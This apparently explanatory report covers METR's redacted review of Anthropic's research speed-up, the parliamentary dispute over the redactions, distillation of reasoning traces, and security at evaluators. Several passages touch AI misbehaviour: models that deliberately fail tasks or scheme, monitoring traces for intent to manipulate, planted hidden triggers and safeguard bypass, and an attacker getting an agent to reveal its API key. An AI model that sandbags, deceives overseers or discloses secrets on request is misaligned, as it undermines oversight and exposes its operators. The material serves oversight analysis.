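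*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected. One of the most useful things METR learned was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may matter as much as the redactions, because outsiders have few other ways to find out how much of its resources a company devotes to safety.

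METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Twice as fast, with wide margins

Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

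Part of the evidence is a measure called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

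When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. However, the newest unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace.

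METR also estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase in pace, perhaps 80%. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said that some experiments had previously not seemed worth a day or two of programming, and that with AI the staff now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

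In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees voted by emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their own work, and the average answer was about twelve times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and three days to run. If AI cuts the programming time to a twelfth, the experiment takes a little over three days instead of five, which is about 1.6 times faster.

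Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story, simplified the result to say that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's claim is about tasks that somebody can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks.

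METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks they should have. That makes it less likely that METR read its own fears into ambiguous data.

### What readers couldn't see

METR's report included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Going by the accounts of Bot Mutiny and of Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, the published findings and the missing evidence compare roughly like this:

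| Subject | What METR published | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | The AECI estimates with their ranges, and an overall judgement | Key intermediate measures |
| Better algorithms | That faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Limits on going faster | That METR found no clear bottleneck | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
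| What comes next | Staff reports of "signs of life" in autonomous research | Forecasts of future models' results |

METR could publish the emoji poll, which it hardly trusted, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress. The row on limits is the most worrying, because if little limits further acceleration, governments have less time than they may think, and readers have to take METR's word for that.

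From the public evidence alone, a careful reader could reasonably estimate the pace at 1.4, the figure for all developers, or somewhere between that and 1.9. METR reached "about twice" partly from material the public can't see. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. He is probably right, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Another team with the same data might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5, but for now no other team can analyse it.

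METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its comments on the redactions may be politer than they would otherwise have been.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the cuts on X, saying that the details had commercial value and might help other labs speed up. He conceded that the cuts would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The Associated Press reported the post, and Brinsa quotes it: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

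Faisal reports that Anthropic received the full text on 22 October, two weeks before publication. That left little time to decide, passage by passage, what a competitor could use. People who redact in a hurry have reason to cut too much, because they would be blamed for a leak and nobody outside would notice an unnecessary cut.

Readers got more warning than they had earlier in the year. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had also relied substantially on non-public evidence about research acceleration, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions this but says METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the information out. By November, METR's standard terms let it tell readers that most of the key evidence was missing.

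### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a developer's own written assessment of the dangers of its models, and gave METR a fuller private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic reported in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

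Anthropic's public sentence reflected its best guess. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" is likely to imagine a factor of perhaps 1.5 and to think the company had ruled out 2, which it had not done in the private version.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that from her reading the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

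The words "roughly two" neither describe a method nor hint at one, so it is hard to see how they could have helped a rival. The private wording also became public in November, while Anthropic still had a right to redact METR's review. So the passage either was never dangerous to publish or stopped being dangerous in about three months, and the first seems more likely. However, Anthropic let METR publish a comparison that makes the company look less than candid, which is some evidence that it wasn't using its redaction right mainly to avoid embarrassment.

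### The letters between Parliament and Anthropic

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the METR report. According to Faisal, he asked for the unredacted report, or the missing material in some other form, and for the basis for each redaction. The letter gave the company until 4 December.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already investigating AI and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October. On 18 November it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. One is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Another is that no law gives the UK power to demand access to models, so the AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation.

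White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the findings were serious. The committee had asked about each redaction, but White gave one reason for all of them. They removed confidential information that White described as "highly commercially sensitive, and which could accelerate other AI developers", so Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the missing passages. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

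Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that leading AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. As of 5 December, that deadline has not passed.

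### Would the evidence speed up rivals?

Some of the redacted evidence would probably help competitors. Suppose the speed at which a lab can automate its research might be limited by a shortage of chips, a shortage of good practice tasks for the models, or the time people need to check the models' work. If Anthropic had spent six months learning that only the checking mattered, a rival who read the analysis could skip those six months. Anthropic's actual findings are secret, but a detailed account of bottlenecks is the kind of document that would contain such a lesson.

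The risk of publishing the other items depends more on how much detail they contain. Rivals already know that algorithms have improved, so they would learn little from a single estimate of the gains, but they could use an estimate broken down by method to decide where to look. Forecasts wouldn't help a rival build a model, but they could make the race worse. A company that learned that Anthropic expected a large jump by spring might cut short its own safety testing to keep up.

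This argument fits Anthropic's public position. According to White's letter, chief executive Dario Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that wants everyone to slow down has a good reason not to publish advice on going faster. If it published everything, the leading labs might gain little, since they are probably learning the same lessons, but those further behind could catch up, and a slowdown is harder to agree on when more companies are at the front.

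However, Anthropic has already released what may be the most encouraging information for its rivals. Any lab unsure whether to put more effort into automating research now knows that METR thinks automation has helped double Anthropic's pace and sees no clear limit ahead. Anthropic was right to accept the risk of speeding up rivals so that the public could know this. But it could have weighed the redacted evidence the same way, comparing the risk of releasing each item with the value of informing people. A rough range for algorithmic progress, or a list of possible bottlenecks without the solutions, might have supported METR's conclusions without helping rivals much, though some of the evidence may have been too sensitive even for that.

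Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted passages after, say, a year, because research secrets lose value quickly. By then the models in the forecasts would already exist, and readers could check whether the forecasts had been right. White's letter doesn't mention a release date.

Secrecy can also make a race worse. A government that wanted to impose Amodei's speed limit would have to decide what to measure, how to tell a temporary jump from a lasting one, and how much of the speed to attribute to AI. METR spent eleven weeks on questions like these, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for answering them. Legislators who can't see that evidence are less likely to pass a good law, or any law. It isn't obvious whether publishing it would help rivals or lawmakers more, but Anthropic can avoid that tradeoff if it can show lawmakers the evidence without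 publishing it.

### Is a committee the same as the public?

Rivals could use the evidence only if it reached them. Anthropic evidently trusted METR's staff not to pass it on, since it showed them everything it later redacted. To refuse the committee because rivals might use the evidence, Anthropic would have to believe that MPs were much more likely than METR's staff to leak it. White does not argue this in the letter, but goes straight from saying the information is sensitive to refusing to share it.

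There is a decent argument for trusting METR with more than the committee, though. METR is bound by contract and trains its people to keep secrets. The committee has eleven members from three parties, plus staff, and the courts can't punish MPs for what they say in Parliament, so an MP could read out a paragraph in a debate and leave Anthropic with no legal remedy. In 2018, another Commons committee, which was investigating disinformation, compelled a businessman who was suing Facebook to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, then published about 250 pages of them. The members thought this was in the public interest, and many people agreed, but Anthropic's lawyers would still need to take it into account.

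Anthropic may also worry about setting a precedent. If it gives the report to a committee in London, committees in Brussels, Ottawa and Canberra can ask for it too, and every copy raises the chance of a leak.

These arguments justify caution in how Anthropic shares the report, but not a refusal to share it. Byrne's committee has said that it doesn't need the document in its original form. Anthropic could let members read it at its London office, without phones or copies, as courts do with source code. Or the AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read the unredacted version and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The institute has staff who can interpret training measurements, which few MPs can do. But it is part of the government, which the committee is supposed to scrutinise, so the committee might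 reasonably want to choose its own adviser as well.

The committee of MPs could find out whether the redacted passages are as sensitive as Anthropic claims, which at present only Anthropic and METR know. If the committee saw the passages and agreed they were dangerous, it would also make Anthropic's case to the public far better than the company can. But it couldn't resolve in an afternoon the evidence that METR's researchers still found ambiguous after eleven weeks of data and interviews.

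### The case for compulsion

Byrne can ask, and Commons committees have a formal power to send for documents, but enforcing it against an American company would be difficult. According to the committee's own report, most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's reach. The US Congress is better placed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require it to provide testimony or documents, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He would have liked fewer redactions in the public version but accepts them: "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it." He still wants Congress to see the full version, along with everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. Cotra goes further, arguing that companies should make evidence about risk public.

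The main argument for a subpoena is that the company sets the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power halfway through, and METR could do little except tell readers. METR also has to think about whether it will be invited back, while Congress can ask why Anthropic dropped the check without needing an invitation.

But Anthropic faces this demand only because it gave METR access. If a lab had refused, there would be no unredacted report for Congress to demand. If the first company to open its records to an evaluator gets a subpoena as a result, the next one may refuse the evaluator, or agree only if the evaluator writes down nothing sensitive. Congress could avoid much of this by asking every leading developer for the same kinds of records, such as measurements of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, whether or not an outsider has written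 about them. Legislators could then compare the companies, and no company would be worse off for having cooperated with METR. Staff could review the records in closed session with technical advisers who don't work for any of the labs. The records could still leak, and a leak would do more damage with several companies' secrets in one place, so Congress would have to protect them better than it protects most of its papers.

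## Could rivals copy a model from the reasoning that evaluators see?

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's outputs, a technique called distillation. The rival doesn't need to learn anything about how the developer built the original. The rival's model usually learns more if the outputs include the original's reasoning, so companies have a commercial motive to hide reasoning traces. But evaluators need those traces to tell whether a model couldn't do a task or deliberately failed it.

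### How distillation works

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and common method, which labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Someone who wanted to distil a rival's model would do roughly this:

1. Collect prompts, for instance 10,000 mathematics problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the replies.
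3. Train the student on the replies. At each point in a reply the student guesses the next word, and training adjusts it so that the teacher's actual word becomes more likely.
4. Test the student on problems it hasn't seen.

Suppose one of the problems asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A student that sees only the answer, 400, learns nothing it can use on other questions. A trace might show the model subtracting the 500 even numbers and the 200 multiples of 5, noticing that it has subtracted the 100 multiples of 10 twice, and adding them back to get 400. The model might then check the result on the numbers from 1 to 10, of which four are left. A student that sees the trace can reuse both the method and the habit of checking.

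A trace also gives the student far more text to learn from. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on R1's replies to 10,000 questions. R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its traces averaged about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. It scored 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone and 43.7% after training on the full traces. But the same traces helped Qwen less at programming, and they made a second student, Llama-3.1-8B, worse at it.

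Rivals can also use a developer's model to grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Grading requires live access to the model, so a file of saved traces wouldn't be enough.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It decided to show users a model-written summary of the reasoning instead of the raw trace. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mentions three considerations behind this decision: user experience, "competitive advantage", and the option of monitoring the traces.

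OpenAI gave the fullest explanation of the monitoring argument. It hoped to read o1's traces for signs of bad intentions, such as a plan to manipulate the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to write traces that follow company policies or please users. But traces written freely may contain things that a company doesn't want customers to read, so OpenAI hid them. The company admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

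OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer, took it to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. He was unhappy with the decision.

Of the three considerations, only competitive advantage is a reason to withhold traces from evaluators. Evaluators don't mind unpolished traces, and the monitoring argument supports giving them access, since much of what they want to do is read traces for signs of bad intentions.

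Commercial services now normally hide the traces, as Zhang and colleagues note. Claude's replies to software developers contain a reference that Anthropic's computers can use to look up the raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In early 2025, researchers could still collect full traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and some used them to train their own model.

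### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI also said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

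Anthropic published numbers eleven days later. It does not sell Claude in China, and it said that three Chinese companies had got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using 25,000 more, in a letter to two senators that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) describes. By September it had identified campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest figures are these:

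| When Anthropic reported it | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million, from April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, from May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million, from May to July |
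| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |

Many of these campaigns tried to obtain Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. In September Anthropic said that Alibaba had converted reasoning transcripts into training data for its Qwen models. Labs also bought transcripts from resellers, who often secretly record their customers' conversations with American models. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that these purchases are harder to stop than direct requests.

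The US government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says that distillation is the core of their strategy for developing AI. Some of its details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 was on sale by mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

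### How much did the copying matter?

Critics mostly argue about how much distillation helped the Chinese labs and what to call it. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's distillation is better described as synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he worries that the phrase "distillation attacks" will make people associate an ordinary research method with crime. LawAI quotes the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, but adds that some Chinese developers seem to have gone well beyond ordinary practice.

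One reader summarizes Lambert as arguing that the effect on Chinese labs was real but mixed, and that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible. That was reasonable in February, when DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic had counted, but it is harder to defend after 12 million exchanges in two weeks. Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, thinks losing access would be a temporary setback for the labs that rely on distillation, and that the big technology companies would suffer least.

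Anthropic has an interest here beyond protecting Claude. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai points out that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for American controls on exporting AI chips to China. Anthropic's counts come from its own records, but it says it traced some of the accounts to individual researchers, and the companies would be unlikely to run thousands of fake accounts for something they didn't value. So rivals clearly want these outputs, though that doesn't show how useful the outputs are to them.

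### How many traces does an evaluator see?

Evaluators don't usually publish how many traces they collect, but we can make a rough estimate from the sizes of three standard tests. AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, has 30 questions; GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, has 198; and MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, has 500. An evaluator who gave a model ten attempts at each of these 728 questions would collect 7,280 traces. An evaluation with ten times as many questions would produce 72,800.

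At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 2,000 a minute. At that rate, it would have collected as much as the smaller evaluation in under four minutes and as much as the larger one in about 35 minutes. Over three months, the campaign collected about 2,000 times as much as the larger evaluation.

Evaluations of AI agents need a different estimate, because an agent may send hundreds of requests to the model during one task, and each can count as an exchange. If METR ran an agent 1,000 times with 200 requests each time, that would be 200,000 exchanges, and Alibaba's total would still be over 700 times larger.

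So evaluators see very little compared with what rivals have already taken. That doesn't settle the question, because a student model can learn something useful without millions of traces.

### How few traces are enough?

The best-known evidence comes from *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on those for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 of 30 questions (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). When they also forced the model to keep reasoning, it reached 56.7%, close to the 60.0% of the Gemini model that produced the traces. The score improved even though an automatic grader judged only about 54% of the traces correct.

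Work from 2026 points the same way, with different students and tests:

| Traces | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Muennighoff and colleagues | 50.0% on AIME 2024, up from 26.7% |
| 10,000 | *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) | 28.1% on AIME 2025 for a very small student, against 22.0% for one trained on 600,000 |
| 50,000 | the same study | 35.1% on AIME 2025 |
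| 100,000 | *Ring-Zero* (2026) | Better students than 800,000 traces from R1 produced |

An evaluator's 7,280 traces fall well within this range. They might also make good training data, since evaluators choose hard and varied questions, as Muennighoff and colleagues did. A developer therefore has some reason to worry about showing a few thousand traces to an outsider.

But these studies measure how much a weak student gains, and the first gains are the easiest. A version of Qwen trained on 800,000 traces from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The first 1,000 traces added about 23 points, and using 800,000 added about 23 more, though the comparison is rough because the two students had different teachers. Muennighoff and colleagues called it an open question whether 1,000 traces could ever match the larger set.

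Alibaba and Moonshot already have models that reason at length, so they have presumably made the easy gains. They want the abilities that only the best American models have, especially in long tasks such as software engineering, and evidently thought them worth tens of millions of requests. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but that could still be far more than an evaluation produces.

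A weaker lab could benefit from 7,000 traces when teaching its first model to reason, but it can get them from an open model instead of stealing them from an evaluator. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough teachers that labs don't need Claude or GPT. The one worrying case left is when the evaluator holds traces from a model much better than any that rivals can access, probably because the developer hasn't released it.

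### Do summaries protect a model?

If a rival could learn as much from the summaries that any customer sees, an evaluator's raw traces would give it no extra help in copying the model. The evidence suggests that summaries partly protect a model.

Zhang and colleagues found that training a student model directly on summaries and answers often made it worse. So they trained a helper model to expand a summary and answer into a long, plausible reasoning trace, and trained the student on these invented traces. When R1 was the teacher and the helper had been trained on a much weaker model's traces, the student's JEEBench score rose from 28.3% to 36.3%. Training on R1's real traces raised it to 43.7%, so the invented traces produced about half the gain.

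In their attack on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173. With the weak helper, the student reached 31.6% on JEEBench, three points more than it scored without training. With a helper based on R1, it reached 43.7%, the same score it got from training on R1's own traces. On that test, the attacker therefore gained nothing from GPT-5.4 mini that R1 hadn't already provided, although the invented traces did help a little on MATH500. The authors expect the method to work best when the teacher is much stronger than any model the attacker can use freely.

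*Compress-Distill* (2026) shortened real traces instead. The shortened traces used 12% to 30% of the training tokens, but student models learned less from them than from the full traces at every scale. Raw traces are therefore more useful to a rival than summaries, and a developer that shares them with an evaluator is handing over something valuable.

### Three ways the traces could reach a rival

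The evaluator might train on the traces or sell them. Training would be cheap, since *s1* took about seven chip-hours. A contract can forbid both uses, and a cap on the number of traces would limit the damage. But a cap low enough to make the traces useless for training would also spoil the evaluation, because 1,000 traces is only ten attempts at each of 100 exercises. The choice of evaluator probably matters more than the cap. A nonprofit that only tests models has little use for training data, while a consultancy that builds AI tools for clients might use it. A developer could also watermark the traces with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, to help identify the source of a leak. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether watermarks would survive their method.

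A third party might steal the traces from the evaluator. As with training data, the developer's best protection is to keep the traces on its own computers and forbid bulk export, so that the evaluator takes away only scores, notes and a few passages. An intruder in the evaluator's network would then find very little. Capping how much the evaluator receives helps less, because a thief could still steal everything under the cap.

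Stealing a model's transcripts from an evaluator would be more attractive if the model were unreleased. A rival can already buy a released model's conversations from resellers or pay for its own, so breaking into an evaluator would add only the raw reasoning. With an unreleased model, the evaluator may hold the only copies of its conversations and reasoning outside the company. Anthropic says the campaigns it found all targeted models on general release, and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. If rivals wanted those models' reasoning, an evaluator with a large archive of it would be an obvious target. Developers therefore have good reason to insist on tighter limits for unreleased models than for those already on sale.

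A rival might also collect traces from the evaluator's published reports, but this is the least serious of the risks. If each report quoted 20 complete traces, a rival would need 50 reports to collect the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Evaluators also tend to quote passages in which the model cheats or schemes, and few companies would want to train their own models on those. Publishing only excerpts nearly eliminates this risk, though an evaluator that wanted to release its whole archive so that others could check its work would be in conflict with the developer.

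None of these risks justifies barring evaluators from reading the traces entirely. The big developers seem to agree, since METR saw raw reasoning from all four companies in its 2026 exercise.

### When an evaluation looks like an attack

Measures against distillation can also interfere with honest testing. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests concentrated on a few valuable abilities, and an evaluator who runs the same hacking exercises ten times each produces the same pattern.

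If the developer only blocks the account, the evaluator will notice and can complain. But NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Academic researchers are developing ways to do this. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that change which words the teacher model chooses so that a student model learns less from them. One trace in the study starts sensibly and then repeats a single word over and over. The study also found that such defences are weaker than they seem, since a student that gave more weight to the most useful traces scored roughly 50% higher than one that treated them all alike.

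An evaluator whose traces had been altered in this way might mistake garbled reasoning for a lack of ability, or a missing step for an attempt to hide something. A developer can easily prevent this by exempting the evaluator's accounts and saying so in writing. Independent researchers who test public models without an agreement have no such assurance. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because fraudsters often used them to gain access. A developer that alters suspicious responses could at least tell researchers whether theirs were altered before they publish under their own names.

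## Can evaluators protect what they are shown from theft?

A rival that wants a developer's training recipe, or the reasoning of an unreleased model, could try to steal it from an evaluator instead of from the developer. Each outside organisation that holds a password, a model or a confidential document is another possible target, and the developer has limited say over its security. Even at an honest and discreet evaluator, one careless employee can make a theft possible.

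In 2026, hackers attacked METR twice, and unauthorized users accessed an unreleased Anthropic model with a contractor's login. But developers have security breaches too, so a fair test of the security argument for withholding information is whether evaluators protect it less well than developers do.

### Seven kinds of threat

Hurel and colleagues, who wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and sorted the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories:

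- Model theft: someone copies the model, either through distillation or by taking its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.
- Safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards with carefully written prompts.
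- Accidental exposure: someone leaves sensitive material open by mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone steals a password or key.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access keeps working after the job is over, and an intruder uses it.

Stolen credentials and leftover access make all the other threats worse, so Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to manage them carefully in every evaluation, however shallow. They also rated each threat as low, medium or high for each kind of access. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. Their high ratings, with protections they recommend against those threats, are roughly these:

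| What the evaluator can do | Threats rated high | Suggested protections |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read replies, including reasoning traces | Safety bypass | A time limit on testing, and agreed rules for reporting flaws |
| Read the weights and the model's internal workings | Model theft, accidental exposure | Secure computers that allow no export |
| Change the weights or the safeguards | Manipulation, safety bypass, use in real attacks, access persistence | Isolated environments for retraining, and credentials that expire |
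| See the training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Approval only for those who need it |
| See the developer's test data and results | Accidental exposure | Staff training and secure handling |
| Reach the servers that run the model | Credential compromise, access persistence | Physical security keys, and credentials that expire |

The ratings are only the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues warn that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies have disclosed few incidents. Overall, they consider permission to change the model the riskiest kind of access, and prompts and test results the least risky. This helps evaluators, because prompts, reasoning traces and test results make up much of what they ask for. The one high rating for prompts is for safety bypass, and it matters little when the model is already on sale, because any customer can try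 to bypass its safeguards.

The recommendations are weaker for the riskiest access, since the list of remedies includes none for manipulation. But Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical measures, including security keys and automatic expiry. So if a developer refuses access because the evaluator's security is poor, the developer is responsible for part of the remedy.

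### How METR guards its secrets

METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

1. Material it has published.
2. Ordinary model access, meaning unpublished results and transcripts from public models, and the API keys to those models. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the key's owner.
3. Sensitive model access, meaning output from unreleased models, hidden reasoning traces, and keys to either of these or to a model without its safeguards.
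4. Highly sensitive information, such as a model's architecture, training process or release date, or an incident inside the company.

METR applies its information barriers between projects to categories 3 and 4, and keeps the rules for categories 1 and 2 lighter so that researchers can work quickly.

METR described its security practices in more detail in February 2026. For each evaluation, it makes a secret copy of its code that only people on the project can open. Staff use the animal codenames even when both speakers know which model they mean, and call the developer something like "the playful-panda lab". Staff need a phishing-resistant login, and most services accept only approved devices. If nobody resolves a security alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it.

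These measures helped METR get a certification called SOC 2 Type I, for which an outside auditor checks whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. The stricter Type II also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, so a developer deciding how much to trust an evaluator would learn more from it. The first theft from METR happened about a month after it described these measures, on a server they didn't cover.

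### The stolen key

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher managed the agents through an app on the internet that was meant to require a Google login. An AI had written the app's code, which contained a flaw that silently turned off the login check. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the app.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. After finding the app, the attacker asked one of the agents to reveal its API key, then set up a separate way back into the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model usage.

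METR missed this partly because its large evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce many spurious error messages, so odd activity didn't stand out. Some users of its usage dashboard also couldn't see requests the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits. METR got no bill because the developer had given it free credits, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR says it alerted the developer, which suggests the developer hadn't noticed either.

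The key belonged to category 2. It worked only for public models, so the attacker got free use of models that anyone can buy. The researcher had no access to anything in categories 3 or 4. METR found nothing else compromised, and its security consultant, Calif, validated its findings and made its own assessment.

The barriers limited the damage, but the theft went unnoticed for three weeks. If the key had given access to an unreleased model, the thief could have collected enough output to distil it. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for replies from GPT-5.4 mini, $600,000 would buy about 35 million replies. A top model might cost 20 times as much, but the same money would still buy about 1.7 million, far more than an evaluation usually produces. A working key can therefore be worth much more to a rival than the evaluator's whole archive.

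METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials, and wiped the researcher's laptop after copying it for the investigation. It then clarified its rules about putting METR's keys or data on personal machines, and it now reviews any app that researchers want to put on the internet. It also added spending alerts to keys where possible.

### The exposed query tool

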